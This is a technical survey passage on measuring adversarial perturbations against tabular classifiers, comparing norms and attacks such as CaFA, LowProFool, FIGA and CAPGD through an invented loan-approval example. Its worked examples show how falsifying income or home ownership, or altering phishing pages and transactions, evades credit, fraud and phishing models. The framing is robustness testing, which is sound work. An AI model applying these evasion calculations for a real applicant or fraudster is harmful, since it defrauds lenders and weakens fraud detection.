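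An attack that searches for the smallest change may also stop far from it. Logistic regression is linear, so the smallest L2 change is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights. Against this model on the breast cancer data, DeepFool's changes averaged 1.70 and C&W's 0.44, so DeepFool's were far above the minimum. C&W succeeded on 90.6% of rows and DeepFool on 98.4%, a difference too small to explain the gap. However, C&W succeeded on fewer than 30% of rows in every dataset against the linear support vector classifier.

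Some individual changes were extreme. In one COMPAS record, DeepFool changed a defendant's age from 80 to 18 and prior offences from 0 to 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45". In a diabetes record, LowProFool raised a patient's body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1.

### Few fields, any size

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, argue that an attack on a table should minimise L0 rather than L1, L2 or L-infinity. Their main reason is that fields such as salary describe tangible facts, so each false value takes effort in the real world. They also argue that differences in scale make the other norms misleading, since the smallest and largest values in their loan data are about a billion apart. The scale argument is weak because rescaling the columns, as they did, removes most of the problem. This objection doesn't apply to the effort argument, which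 doesn't depend on units.

In each round, their attack picks the alterable field with the steepest gradient among those it hasn't yet used and adds it to the set of fields it may change. It then moves every field in the set, corrects any illegal values and stops if the model makes a wrong prediction. They tested it on 500 rows each from home loans, intensive-care records and Airbnb listings. The Airbnb model predicts a price, so an attack on it succeeded if it moved the logarithm of the price by more than 0.75.

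| Data | Fields in the table | Fields changed | Numeric fields changed | L1 size of numeric changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 52 | 2.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 98.2% |
| Intensive care | 126 | 3.51 | 1.64 | 4.96 | 94.4% |
| Airbnb | 157 | 5.28 | 0.95 | 4.25 | 99.8% |

Most successful attacks changed only one or two fields. The attack was free to change every alterable field, so these small counts, which are averages, weren't the result of a tight budget. The success rates are for a neural network that the researchers trained as a substitute for their real targets, which were tree-based. When they tried the same rows on gradient-boosted trees, 38% of the loan attacks still worked, as did 27% of the intensive-care attacks and 14% of the Airbnb attacks.

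An attack that alters only one field can still change it enormously. Mathov and colleagues included the L1 column to look for unusually large numeric changes, and it suggests that there were some. For the loan data, dividing 6.71 by 0.67 gives about 10 units per altered numeric field. The researchers scaled each column either to between 0 and 1 or to standard deviations. If the L1 figures use those units, most of that change must be in standard deviations, because a column that runs from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1. For the invented lender, 10 standard deviations of income is $600,000. A loan officer would be more likely to question that than $18,000 of extra income combined with two smaller changes.

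L0 is also awkward for gradient attacks. The number of changed features doesn't drop until a field returns exactly to its original value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes an attack that alters a compressed version of the row and then rebuilds the full row from it. Adding a penalty on the number of changed features made almost no difference. The average stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 features, close to 40% of the total, at every penalty weight tested. Undoing changes one by one after the attack reduced the count in only one combination of dataset and model.

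Adding fields one at a time, as Mathov and colleagues do, avoids the problem but may miss a smaller set that would also work. The method in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) is also built around L0. On the Coil2000 data, one of seven standardised tables in that study, it changed far fewer features than a baseline that minimised L2. The study counts a feature as changed only if the change exceeds a threshold. Gradient attacks leave many tiny changes, so an L0 figure means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

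### Limiting size and number together

Ben-Tov and colleagues object to using either kind of limit alone, because L2 or L-infinity lets an attack alter many fields and L0 lets it alter a field by any amount. CaFA combines the two by changing the value in each ordered column by at most ε = 1/30 of the column's range, then reducing the number of changed fields as far as it can. Changes to categorical fields count only towards the number of changed fields.

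TabPGD, an adapted version of PGD, enforces the size limit. It starts from a random valid row within the limit. After each step, it also rounds whole-number columns and picks a valid category for each categorical field. It stops as soon as the model's prediction is wrong, so the final change is often well below the limit.

A second stage, CWL0, then reduces the number of fields. It adapts a method that Carlini and Wagner developed for images. After a run of TabPGD, it gives each field an importance score,

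pᵢ = gᵢ · δᵢ / Rᵢ

where gᵢ is the field's gradient, δᵢ its change and Rᵢ its range. It freezes the field with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again on the rest. This continues for up to 30 rounds, or until the attack stops improving. For the invented applicant, a thirtieth of the range is $1,300 of the loan amount, which moves the default score by only 0.10, so the loan would be the first field to freeze. The two accounts that the limit allows move the score by 0.15 and would freeze next. Income alone can move it by 1.0, more than the 0.6 required, so the attack would end with a single false statement of about $40,000.

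Finally, a solver adjusts the row to satisfy rules that the researchers mined from the training data. The table gives results for neural networks on three datasets, with the number of fields in brackets. "Search" is the slower attack that Simonetto's group developed, which works by trial and selection and has access to the same rules. The last column gives the share of rows that fooled the model and obeyed the rules. The number of fields changed and the sizes are averages over those rows.

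| Data | Attack | Fields changed | Largest change, share of range | Fooled the model and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (10) | TabPGD | 5.54 | 0.007 | 19.3% |
| | TabPGD + CWL0 | 2.07 | 0.0005 | 47.4% |
| | TabPGD + CWL0 + solver | 3.07 | 0.020 | 58.5% |
| | Search | 2.03 | 0.200 | 43.5% |
| Bank marketing (11) | TabPGD | 6.17 | 0.012 | 9.9% |
| | TabPGD + CWL0 | 2.90 | 0.007 | 16.0% |
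| | TabPGD + CWL0 + solver | 4.07 | 0.012 | 27.3% |
| | Search | 2.78 | 0.070 | 8.8% |
| Adult (13) | TabPGD | 4.44 | 0.011 | 16.3% |
| | TabPGD + CWL0 | 2.32 | 0.007 | 20.4% |
| | TabPGD + CWL0 + solver | 3.19 | 0.011 | 32.4% |
| | Search | 5.95 | 0.090 | 20.5% |

A count of changed fields is misleading on its own, as the phishing rows show. The search attack changed about two fields and the full CaFA attack about three, so the search attack has the smaller L0 distance. But its largest change averaged 20% of the column's range, compared with 2% for CaFA. In the invented lender's income column, those changes would be $400,000 and $40,000.

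Freezing fields roughly halved the number of changes. It also helped rows stay valid, because a field that keeps its original value is less likely to break a rule. On the phishing data, freezing raised the share of rows that fooled the model and obeyed the rules from 19.3% to 47.4% before the solver ran. After the solver ran, freezing lowered that share from 67.0% to 58.5%, and it made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Ben-Tov and colleagues say their attack changes 15–30% of features on average, but on the bank data the full attack changed 37%.

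They also found that the search attack did better when it minimised L2 than when it minimised L-infinity, even though they scored both versions by L-infinity. Minimising the reported norm therefore doesn't necessarily produce the strongest attack under that norm.

To test whether their two limits reflected real effort, they altered 11 real phishing pages by hand, following the attack's instructions. About 55% of the pages evaded the detector. In one case, the changes included lengthening the web address from 112 to 113 characters, removing one digit from it and adding an email function that the page never used. The size limit kept the address almost the same, whereas a drastic change might have meant buying a new domain. Changing few fields left fewer parts of each page to rework. The sample was small, but the work did depend on both the number and the size of the changes.

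CaFA makes the number of changed fields small without capping it. A tester who has a particular attacker in mind can set the cap directly, for example at the number of documents an applicant could plausibly forge. For a linear model with an L-infinity limit and at most k changed fields, the best attack uses the k steepest columns:

smallest successful ε = m / (sum of the k largest |gᵢ|)

This equals the L1 result when k = 1 and the L-infinity result when every column is allowed. For the invented applicant, the smallest ε is 0.67 standard deviations with one field, 0.375 with two and 0.30 with three. At ε = 0.5, the lender's model withstands an applicant who can falsify one field but not one who can falsify two.

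## Counting changes to categories, yes/no fields and whole numbers

The examples so far left home ownership and phone verification unchanged. Suppose the lender's model also adds 0.2 to the default score for renting, and subtracts 0.5 for owning a home and 0.3 for a verified phone. The applicant, who rents and scores 0.6, could then get the loan just by claiming to own a home, which lowers the score by 0.7, to −0.1. Whether a budget allows that lie depends on how the table encodes home ownership.

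With one-hot columns in the order rent, mortgage, own, a renter who falsely claims to own their home changes (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Two columns change by 1 each, so the change has size 1 in L-infinity, √2 (about 1.41) in L2 and 2 in L1. Every other change of category has the same size in each norm, however many categories the field has.

| Encoding | Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
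| One-hot | any category to any other | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| One-hot, one column dropped | to or from the dropped category | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single yes/no column | yes to no, or no to yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integer codes, min-max scaled | one code to another | gap ÷ (K − 1) | gap ÷ (K − 1) | gap ÷ (K − 1) |

Statisticians often drop one of the one-hot columns, because the others already determine it. If the lender drops "rent", a renter is encoded as (0, 0), and changing that entry to claim home ownership moves it an L2 distance of 1. The same claim moves the entry of an applicant with a mortgage by 1.41.

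Integer codes number the K categories from 0 to K − 1, so the distance between two categories depends on the numbering. In alphabetical order (mortgage 0, own 1, rent 2), with the codes scaled to [0, 1], the distance from rent to own is 0.5 and from rent to mortgage is 1. If the codes follow the order rent, mortgage, own, those two distances swap. With the 50 US states in alphabetical order, Alabama is 0.02 from Alaska and 1 from Wyoming. Integer codes make sense only for categories with a real order, such as credit grades from A to G.

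Standardising the 0/1 columns increases the measured size of each flip. A column that holds a 1 in a share p of the rows has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5, so a flip changes the standardised value by at least 2. If only 1% of applicants fall in a category, flipping its column changes the value by about 10.

One-hot encoding avoids imposing a false order on categories, but it makes every change of category large. Such a change measures at least 1 in all these norms, and in min-max units 1 is also the full range of a numeric column. A single budget that allows one false category therefore also allows an income to rise from nothing to $2,000,000. Under L-infinity, a budget below 1 rules out any complete change of category, while a budget of 1 no longer limits anything. Standardising the lender's incomes helps a little, because an L2 budget of 1.41 then allows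 either one false category or about $85,000 of extra income.

### The thresholds at 0.5 and 0.707

Many gradient attacks treat one-hot columns as continuous. They move each column by a fraction, then pick the category with the largest value at the end. Suppose the attack lowers the "rent" column by a and raises the "own" column by b. "Own" wins when b is larger than 1 − a, or

a + b > 1

The category changes when a + b exceeds 1. Under L-infinity, a and b can each be as large as ε, so the category can change once ε exceeds 0.5. Under L2, the smallest perturbation that reaches a total of 1 splits it evenly between a and b, so the threshold is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.707. Under L1, the threshold is 1. A single yes/no column that the software rounds to 0 or 1 flips at 0.5 in every norm.

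L-infinity limits each column separately, so a budget above 0.5 lets the attack change every categorical field in the table at once. Under L2, all fields share one budget, and changing m one-hot fields takes 0.707·√m, which is 1 for two fields and 1.41 for four.

These thresholds apply to the distance measured before the attack picks whole categories. Afterwards, the same category change measures 1 in L-infinity and 1.41 in L2, so an attack can stay within the budget during the search but exceed it in the final row. The table shows which of the applicant's two fields can change if the attack leaves the numeric columns unchanged.

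| ε | L-infinity, before picking | L-infinity, final row | L2, before picking | L2, final row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| 0.6 | both | neither | phone only | neither |
| 0.8 | both | neither | either, not both | neither |
| 1.0 | both | both | both | phone only |
| 1.5 | both | both | both | either, not both |
| 2.0 | both | both | both | both |

At exactly 0.5 the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Python rounds 0.5 to the nearest even number, which is 0, so a "yes" can become a "no" but not the reverse.

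If ε is small, these fields can't change to a new valid value, and the attack gives no warning of this. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attack moves the applicant's row to 0.7 "rent", 0.3 "own" and 0.3 "phone verified". Those fractions lower the score by 0.30 and the numeric changes lower it by another 0.60, so the attack seems to succeed with a score of −0.30. Once the software restores whole categories and whole numbers of accounts, the score is 0.05 and the lender still refuses. A tester would record the model as robust at 0.3, although one false answer about home ownership is enough to reverse the refusal.

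The freeze also ends abruptly. Raising ε from 0.49 to 0.51 lets the numeric columns move this applicant's score by only 0.04 more. But if the tester checks the distance before picking categories, the same increase also releases both frozen fields, which together can move the score by 1.0. A tester can detect a freeze by counting how many categorical fields the attack changed across all test rows. If it changed none, the budget probably ruled those changes out.

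### What ε = 0.5 means in the Constrained Adaptive Attack

Simonetto and colleagues' view that L2 suits both numerical and categorical features is true in a narrow sense. On one-hot columns, every change of category is the same L2 distance, so no false order is imposed. But *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* argues that L2 suits the two kinds of feature poorly, because changing a one-hot category always produces a large, fixed distance, while a much smaller numeric change may fool the model just as well. A tester must then either rule out most changes of category or allow excessive numeric ones. The arithmetic above supports this objection, since L2 can be calculated for both kinds of feature but no single ε limits both sensibly.

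How much the problem affects their results depends on the encoding, which they don't name when they set ε to 0.5. There are several clues to which one they used. They one-hot encoded the Lending Club data, turning 28 features into 47 inputs. *TabularBench*, a later benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, is built on the same attack, and its example code min-max scales the numbers and one-hot encodes the categories. Its distance function subtracts one row from the other and takes the norm. Its documentation describes the scaler as "used to transform the inputs", and the standard call in its *Quickstart* specifies L2 without giving an ε or an encoding.

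Min-max scaling with one-hot columns is therefore the most likely reading. But none of these descriptions specifies which version of a row is passed to the distance function, so they don't establish what the 0.5 was measured on. Anyone running the code can check by changing one category in a copy of a row and printing the distance between the two rows, where a result of 1.41 means the columns are one-hot.

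The attack checks the distance on the finished row, which contains no half-categories, so the lower thresholds of 0.5 and 0.707 don't help the attacker here. The possible encodings have these consequences at ε = 0.5:

| Columns used for the distance | Yes/no fields | Fields with three or more categories |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, 0 and 1 | frozen | frozen |
| One-hot, standardised | frozen | frozen |
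| Integer codes, min-max scaled | frozen | can move up to half the range of codes |

Yes/no fields are frozen in all three cases. On the most likely reading, every categorical field is frozen too, so the published results cover only attacks on numeric fields. The low robust accuracies would still stand, since the attack succeeded without changing a category. The high ones are less reassuring, because an attack that could also change categories might lower them. For example, the STG network still caught 53.6% of the bad loans under attack, but applicants who could also lie about a category might reduce that figure.

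The same doubt applies to the malware data in the benchmark. Simonetto and colleagues found that all five networks kept a robust accuracy of at least 92%, with or without adversarial training (training on attacked rows). The 24,222 features include the code libraries and functions that each program imports. If those are yes/no columns, as is common in malware detection, an ε of 0.5 is too small for the attack to add or remove any of them, and some of the apparent robustness may come from the budget.

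Varying ε would normally show whether the budget is too small for categories to change, but the Constrained Adaptive Attack experiments used 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5. On one-hot columns, a budget of 1 allows a single yes/no flip and nothing else, while 5 allows up to 12 changes of category. The experiments tested no budget between roughly 1.4 and 2, the range most useful for studying one or two false answers.

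By default, the gradient attack in TabularBench uses an even smaller budget, an L-infinity ε of 8/255 (about 0.03). This is a standard budget for images, but it is far too small to change any 0/1 column in a table.

### Whole numbers

A whole-number field can't change by less than 1, which is 1/R in min-max units and 1/σ in standardised ones. For the lender's open accounts, one step is 0.0125 in min-max units or 0.18 in standardised ones. If ε is smaller than one step, the field can't change, just as a category couldn't. A dependants column that runs from 0 to 6 has min-max steps of 0.167, so an attack with a min-max budget of 0.1 can't change it. Lending Club loans run for either 36 or 60 months, so the min-max scaled term column is in effect a yes/no field, with a single step of 1.

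Rounding can also push a row over the budget. At a standardised ε of 0.1, the attack may close up to 0.55 accounts. Rounding that to one account gives a standardised change of 0.18, which is 82% over the budget. Rounding also exceeds the larger budgets used earlier. At 0.3, 1.65 accounts become 2, a change of 0.36, and at 0.5, 2.75 accounts become 3, a change of 0.55.

Rounding towards the original value avoids this, because it can only shrink a change. The applicant then closes zero, one and two accounts at those three budgets, respectively. But under L2 or L1, the attack may miss changes that the budget allows, because one column can use budget that another leaves unused.

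Under L2, small rounding errors add up across columns. Rounding to the nearest whole number moves a field by at most half a step, which is 0.05 of the range for a field that runs from 0 to 10. Across 50 such fields, the total L2 change can be up to 0.35. If the budget is 0.5, an overshoot of that size would make the reported ε misleading.

### Separate budgets for numbers and categories

The most direct remedy is to set separate budgets for numeric and categorical changes. The lender could allow each numeric column to move by 0.1 standard deviations and let the applicant falsify one categorical field. The numeric changes alone bring the score to 0.44, as before, and adding the false claim of ownership lowers it to −0.26. The model withstands the numeric budget but fails once the applicant can also falsify one field, and this result is more informative than any single ε. CaFA similarly counts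 changed categories without measuring the size of each change.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, built an attack called M-Attack around three limits:

- the L1 size of the numeric changes, at most ε₁
- the number of changed categorical fields, at most ε₂
- a distance designed to keep the altered row close to the pattern of real data, at most ε₃

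The third limit exists because small changes can still produce values that look absurd together. The paper's example is an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent". Only one field differs, but a reviewer or an anomaly detector could easily flag the combination.

Gradients don't work directly on a count of changed fields, so M-Attack replaces each category with a list of probabilities. The applicant's home ownership might become 60% rent, 10% mortgage and 30% own. In each round, the attack calculates how the expected loss depends on the numbers and the probabilities, adjusts both, and brings the numbers back inside their L1 budget. At the end, it draws complete rows from the probabilities and keeps the best one. Each drawn row has whole categories, so the attack doesn't need rounding or a 0.5 threshold.

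The attack controls the number of changed fields only indirectly. For each field it calculates the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of keeping the original category, and it penalises the total above a set level. Because −ln p is never smaller than 1 − p, the total never understates the expected number of changes, but a single draw can still change more fields than the total. With ten categorical fields, each 90% likely to stay the same, the expected number of changes is one, but about 7% of draws change three or more. Keeping the most damaging draw may favour those rows. A tester who promises at most two false categories should count them in each final row and reject rows that exceed the limit.

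Xu and colleagues compared M-Attack with combinations of existing methods, such as a search for the best categories followed by PGD on the numbers. They report that M-Attack was more effective and about as fast or faster, probably because features interact. For example, if a model raises an applicant's score for home ownership only above a certain income, an attack that chooses categories first will find that changing the home ownership field has no effect while income is below that level. Separate budgets therefore don't require separate attacks, and running one attack after the other can make a model look more robust than it is.

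With this approach, researchers must justify two or three limits instead of one. A result such as "72% robust accuracy at ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 1" is harder to rank against other studies, though a lender can more easily tell which changes the limits allow.

### Gower distance

Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower introduced in 1971, combines mixed fields into one number without using encoded columns. Each of the m original fields gets a score sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the distance is their average:

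d(x, x′) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

For a numeric field, sⱼ is the change divided by the range R. For a category or a yes/no field, sⱼ is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. The result doesn't depend on whether the model uses one-hot columns or integer codes, and a change to a yes/no field counts the same as a change to a field with many categories.

However, changing a category still adds a very large amount to the distance. In the lender's five-field table, a false claim of ownership adds 1/5, or 0.2. Adding $30,000 to income, asking for $4,500 less and closing two accounts together add only 0.031. A Gower budget of 0.1 would let the applicant add $1,000,000 to income but not change a single category. Like any measure based on ranges, Gower distance is also sensitive to a single extreme record.

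Averaging across fields also makes the same change measure less in a table with more fields. If the lender's table had 50 fields instead of 5, the same lie would measure 0.02 instead of 0.2, even if the attacker could alter none of the extra fields. Testers can avoid this by summing the distances instead of averaging them, or by counting only fields that the attacker can change.

Gower distance equals L1 distance divided by m, the number of original features, when numbers are min-max scaled and one-hot columns are multiplied by one half. An existing L1 attack can therefore use it after a small change to the inputs. TabularBench supports only L-infinity and L2. Simonetto and colleagues note that to support another distance, the search half of its attack needs only a new distance function, while the gradient half also needs a new projection.

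### Distances in a learned embedding

Gower distance treats every pair of categories as equally far apart, although a renter who claims to have a mortgage may be making a smaller change than one who claims to own outright. An embedding instead represents each category as a list of numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, so the distances between categories come from the data.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* applies this idea to whole rows. The compressed row that its attack alters is a short list of numbers, z. One half of a variational autoencoder, the encoder, produces z, and the other half, the decoder, turns it back into a row. The attack adds a perturbation δ to z and minimises

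λ · (how far the model still favours the true class) + ‖δ‖₂²

where λ sets how much success matters compared with size. After each step the decoder rebuilds a row, and a category changes when another one becomes the decoder's most probable choice. That can take a short move or a long one, depending on the rest of the row, so the fixed cost of √2 disappears. Since size is only a penalty, the method has no ε unless a tester adds one.

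In tests on six datasets and three types of model, this attack produced far fewer statistical outliers than attacks on the original columns, and its performance varied less. The researchers scored it by the share of altered rows that both fooled the model and remained statistically indistinguishable from real data. This is good evidence that the rows look plausible as a group, but it doesn't show that the changes are small, and the attack altered close to 40% of the features.

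The results also depended heavily on how well the autoencoder rebuilds rows, which requires enough training data. An imperfect decoder changes a row even when δ is zero. It might return the applicant's $48,000 income as $51,000, or turn a rare category into a common one, and the latent distance would still be zero. Distances also differ between autoencoders, so retraining one on the same table can alter which changes a given budget allows. A tester who limits ‖δ‖ should therefore also compare the rebuilt row with the original, in dollars, counts and changed categories.

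## Weighting features by importance or by how the data vary

Separate budgets for numbers and categories still treat all numeric columns alike. A lender may want to let applicants misstate some columns more freely than others, and a weighted norm does this by multiplying each entry of the perturbation by a weight before measuring its size:

‖w ⊙ δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w holds one positive weight per column and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A column with weight 2 uses up the budget twice as fast as one with weight 1. If only one column changes, it can change by at most ε divided by its weight, so a column with a weight near 0 can change almost without limit and one with a very large weight can barely change.

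Weighting a column is the same as rescaling it. Multiplying a column's values by w multiplies every change in it by w, so an unweighted norm on the rescaled columns equals the weighted norm on the originals. Choosing a scaler therefore sets the weights. If changes are measured in raw units such as dollars and counts, standardisation gives each column the weight 1/σ and min-max scaling gives it 1/R, where σ is the column's standard deviation and R is its range. If changes are measured in standard deviations, min-max scaling gives each column the weight σ/R. In the invented table, an attacker changing one column alone could then move income by almost eight times as many standard deviations as the loan amount under the same budget.

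Even studies that do not mention weights have used them implicitly. Nassiri and colleagues gave every column the same ε in standardised units, so columns that vary more could change more in their original units. They concede that their largest ε, 0.50, may be unrealistic for some network features.

The formula for a linear model needs only one change, which is to divide each gradient entry by its column's weight:

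smallest successful ε = m / ‖g ÷ w‖q

Multiplying every weight by ten makes a weighted ε ten times larger without changing the attack, so the value is meaningless unless the weights are reported with it.

### LowProFool

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank customer who lies on a loan application and hopes that no expert notices. The expert concentrates on a few fields, such as income and age. The customer should therefore change only fields that the model uses but the expert ignores, such as the number of pets. These changes may attract less attention than changes to income or age, even if their unweighted L2 norm is larger.

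Their attack, LowProFool, looks for the perturbation that minimises

loss(x + δ, t) + λ · ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂

where t is the class the attacker wants, v holds the importance of each column and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises changes to important columns. It starts from the original row, takes small gradient steps and clips each column to its range in the data. From all the versions that changed the model's decision, it returns the one with the smallest weighted norm.

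Ballet and colleagues weighted each column by its absolute Pearson correlation with the label, a number from 0 (no linear relation) to 1, instead of asking experts for weights. They then scaled the list of weights to length 1. They chose this measure for its simplicity and say other definitions would also work.

The choice of λ can decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose income, loan amount and open accounts have correlations of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10 with default, which scale to weights of 0.27, 0.80 and 0.53, and the lender converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic function. The best perturbation then gets the applicant approved only if λ is below about 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2.3, it changes the row, but not enough for approval. Above 2.3, the penalty outweighs any gain, so the best perturbation is no change.

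The experiments used four credit datasets, with 250 test rows and a neural network for each. Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. DeepFool, the comparison attack, minimises plain L2. The sizes below are averages over successful attacks.

| Data | LowProFool: success | Plain L2 | Weighted L2 | DeepFool: success | Plain L2 | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
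| German Credit | 94.0% | 0.344 | 0.039 | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 0.061 | 0.002 | 99.6% | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 0.710 | 0.210 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 0.124 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 0.107 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in plain L2, but 20% to 60% smaller in weighted L2. The single-step attack FGSM did far worse than both. It succeeded on 19.2% of the German rows, 58.8% of the credit card rows and none of the rows in the other datasets. Its successful changes to the German rows averaged 19.69 in plain L2.

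LowProFool's lead over DeepFool in the weighted norm is unsurprising, since only LowProFool is designed to minimise it. Its small loss in success rate is more informative. But the experiment included no loan officers, so it doesn't show that anyone would overlook the changes.

To help interpret the sizes of the changes, Ballet and colleagues compared them with the weighted distance from each row to its nearest neighbour in the data. For the credit card data, the average change was 5.9% of that distance. For the Australian data, it was almost four times that distance, so a typical altered application differed more from its original than the nearest real application did.

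Low weights can also produce conspicuous changes, because the column's range is almost the only limit on how far an attack can change a column with a low weight. That may explain why LowProFool more than doubled one diabetes patient's body mass index.

### Checked fields and the model's favourite fields

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, distinguish between what staff check and what the model relies on. In their norm for fraud detection, a column's weight is

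w = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

where h is 1 if staff check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β set how much each consideration counts. Take α = 1, β = 0.5 and a v between 0 and 1. Checked fields then have weights between 1 and 1.5, and unchecked fields between 0 and 0.5. The cheapest field to change is an unchecked one that the model depends on. If v reaches 1 for such a field, its weight is 0 and the attack can change it by any amount for free.

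Cartella and colleagues attacked an XGBoost model trained on the German Credit data. The model had correctly flagged 82 risky applications in the test set. They assumed staff would check 10 of the 20 fields. None of their three attacks needs access to the model's gradient, and all three succeeded on every application, with or without the custom norm.

| Attack | Checked fields changed, ordinary norm | Checked fields changed, custom norm |
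|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 |

With the custom norm, the Boundary attack changed fewer than three checked fields per application, down from about seven. ZOO changed even fewer with the ordinary norm, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the weights.

They also sent 44 altered transactions to a fraud detection system in live use, and 6 passed without human review. This shows that such attacks can work against a real system. They reported no comparison with transactions altered under an ordinary norm, so the result doesn't show that the weights helped.

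Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, reject LowProFool's premise and change the most important features. Their attack, FIGA, ranks the features with a standard method, such as how well each one separates the classes. It then moves the top n towards the average of the class the attacker wants to imitate. With min-max scaled columns, each chosen feature moves by

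(ε / n) × (sum of the row's scaled values)

FIGA clips the perturbed values to between 0 and 1 and rounds whole-number features towards their original values. The L1 distance it moves a row is therefore at most ε times the sum of the row's values, so at the same ε, a row with high values gets a larger budget than one with low values. The attack uses only the feature ranking and the average feature values, and no gradient.

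On phishing data with 52 features, FIGA evaded two neural networks and a logistic regression every time, with ε between 0.25 and 0.57. Against three tree-based models, it reached success rates of 96% to 99.5%, but only at ε = 4, the largest budget in the search. The average success rate across all datasets and models was 94%.

Those attacks could change any feature by any amount within the budget. When Gressel and colleagues built actual web pages, to which they could only add invisible HTML, the average success rate was much lower. The paper gives this rate as 13.05% in its abstract and 52% in its introduction.

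The disagreement with LowProFool comes largely from the difference in setting. Visitors to a phishing page don't see its feature table, so changing an important feature doesn't necessarily make the page look more suspicious. A loan officer reads the fields that the applicant falsifies, and so is more likely to notice a change to an important one.

### Three meanings of importance

A feature's "importance" can mean how closely experts watch it, how well it predicts the label or how much the model uses it. These often differ. Suppose the lender's high earners tend to ask for larger loans, which hides much of income's effect on default, so that income has a correlation of only 0.05 with default. The model also uses the loan amount, and it relies on income more than any other feature. Staff also check income on every application.

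The table shows the smallest change that gets the invented applicant to the approval threshold under each set of weights. All versions use L2 on standardised columns and allow fractions of an account.

| Source of the weights | Income : loan : accounts | Extra income | Cut in loan | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 : 1 | $22,200 | $2,600 | 0.90 |
| What staff check | 3 : 1 : 1 | $4,900 | $5,100 | 1.78 |
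| Correlation with default | 1 : 3 : 2 | $35,800 | $460 | 0.36 |
| What the model uses | 9 : 7 : 4 | $13,300 | $2,600 | 2.75 |

Correlation with the label was meant to approximate the expert's attention, but here it directs the attack to the field that staff check most. A tester can model a reviewer more accurately by asking reviewers which fields they verify. Correlations are easy to compute, but they also miss relations that aren't roughly linear.

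Weights based on what the model uses also heavily penalize changes to the model's most influential columns, which hides the weaknesses a robustness test is supposed to find. These weights change whenever the lender retrains the model, so the test would apply different budgets to the old and new versions.

### Three rows against 6,597

Simonetto and colleagues compared LowProFool with two attacks that account for a table's rules: CPGD, an earlier constrained version of PGD, and CAPGD, the gradient-based half of their Constrained Adaptive Attack. Across four datasets and five types of neural network, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where both other attacks failed. CPGD succeeded on 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too. LowProFool lowered robust accuracy in only one of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, from 69.5% to 69.2%.

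The scoring didn't suit LowProFool, which minimises a weighted distance. An attack on a row counted as successful only if the change stayed within an unweighted L2 distance of 0.5 and the altered row obeyed every rule of the table. A row could have a very small weighted distance and still exceed the L2 limit. He and colleagues class attacks like LowProFool as unbounded because they don't cap the distance.

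The distance limit probably isn't the main reason for the failure, though. In the original experiments, LowProFool's successful changes to Lending Club rows averaged 0.124 in plain L2. If the units were similar, most of those changes would have been well within the 0.5 limit. The two studies prepared the Lending Club data differently, so this comparison is only rough.

The validity checks are a more likely cause. Simonetto and colleagues list LowProFool as supporting no rules about categories, whole numbers or relations between columns. An attack that changes many columns slightly will almost always violate a repayment formula, while CAPGD recalculates such fields after every step. Other image-style attacks also fail badly without rules. 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were unrealistic before Cartella and colleagues added corrections for column types. Silva and colleagues ran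 the same attack without constraints and got values as high as 247,739 in a one-hot field.

LowProFool's settings may also have hurt its results. Ballet and colleagues tuned the settings on validation rows, whereas the comparison used λ = 8.5 for every dataset and network. On the invented lender's model, that value would stop the attack from changing the applicant's row at all.

Accounting for the rules wasn't enough either, since CPGD did so and succeeded on only 132 rows. Its step size shrinks on a fixed schedule. If each gradient is scaled to length 1, as is common in L2 attacks, ten steps on the published schedule add up to about 0.056, or a ninth of the budget. CAPGD starts with steps of twice the budget and shortens them only when progress stalls.

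Tests with parts of CAPGD removed support this explanation. Without the recalculation of dependent fields, CAPGD still cut one loan network's accuracy from 68.3% to 5.3%, compared with 0.2% for the full attack. Without adaptive steps, it left TabNet's accuracy on the intensive-care data at 42.3% instead of 10.2%.

CAPGD's lead over CPGD is therefore due in large part to its better search, while LowProFool's results in its three rows are due at least as much to rules and settings that didn't fit it. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on LowProFool for tables with strict rules, but it isn't evidence against weighting, because Simonetto and colleagues didn't run CAPGD with a weighted norm. Doing so would require adapting its steps and projection to the weights.

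### Budgets that follow the data's correlations

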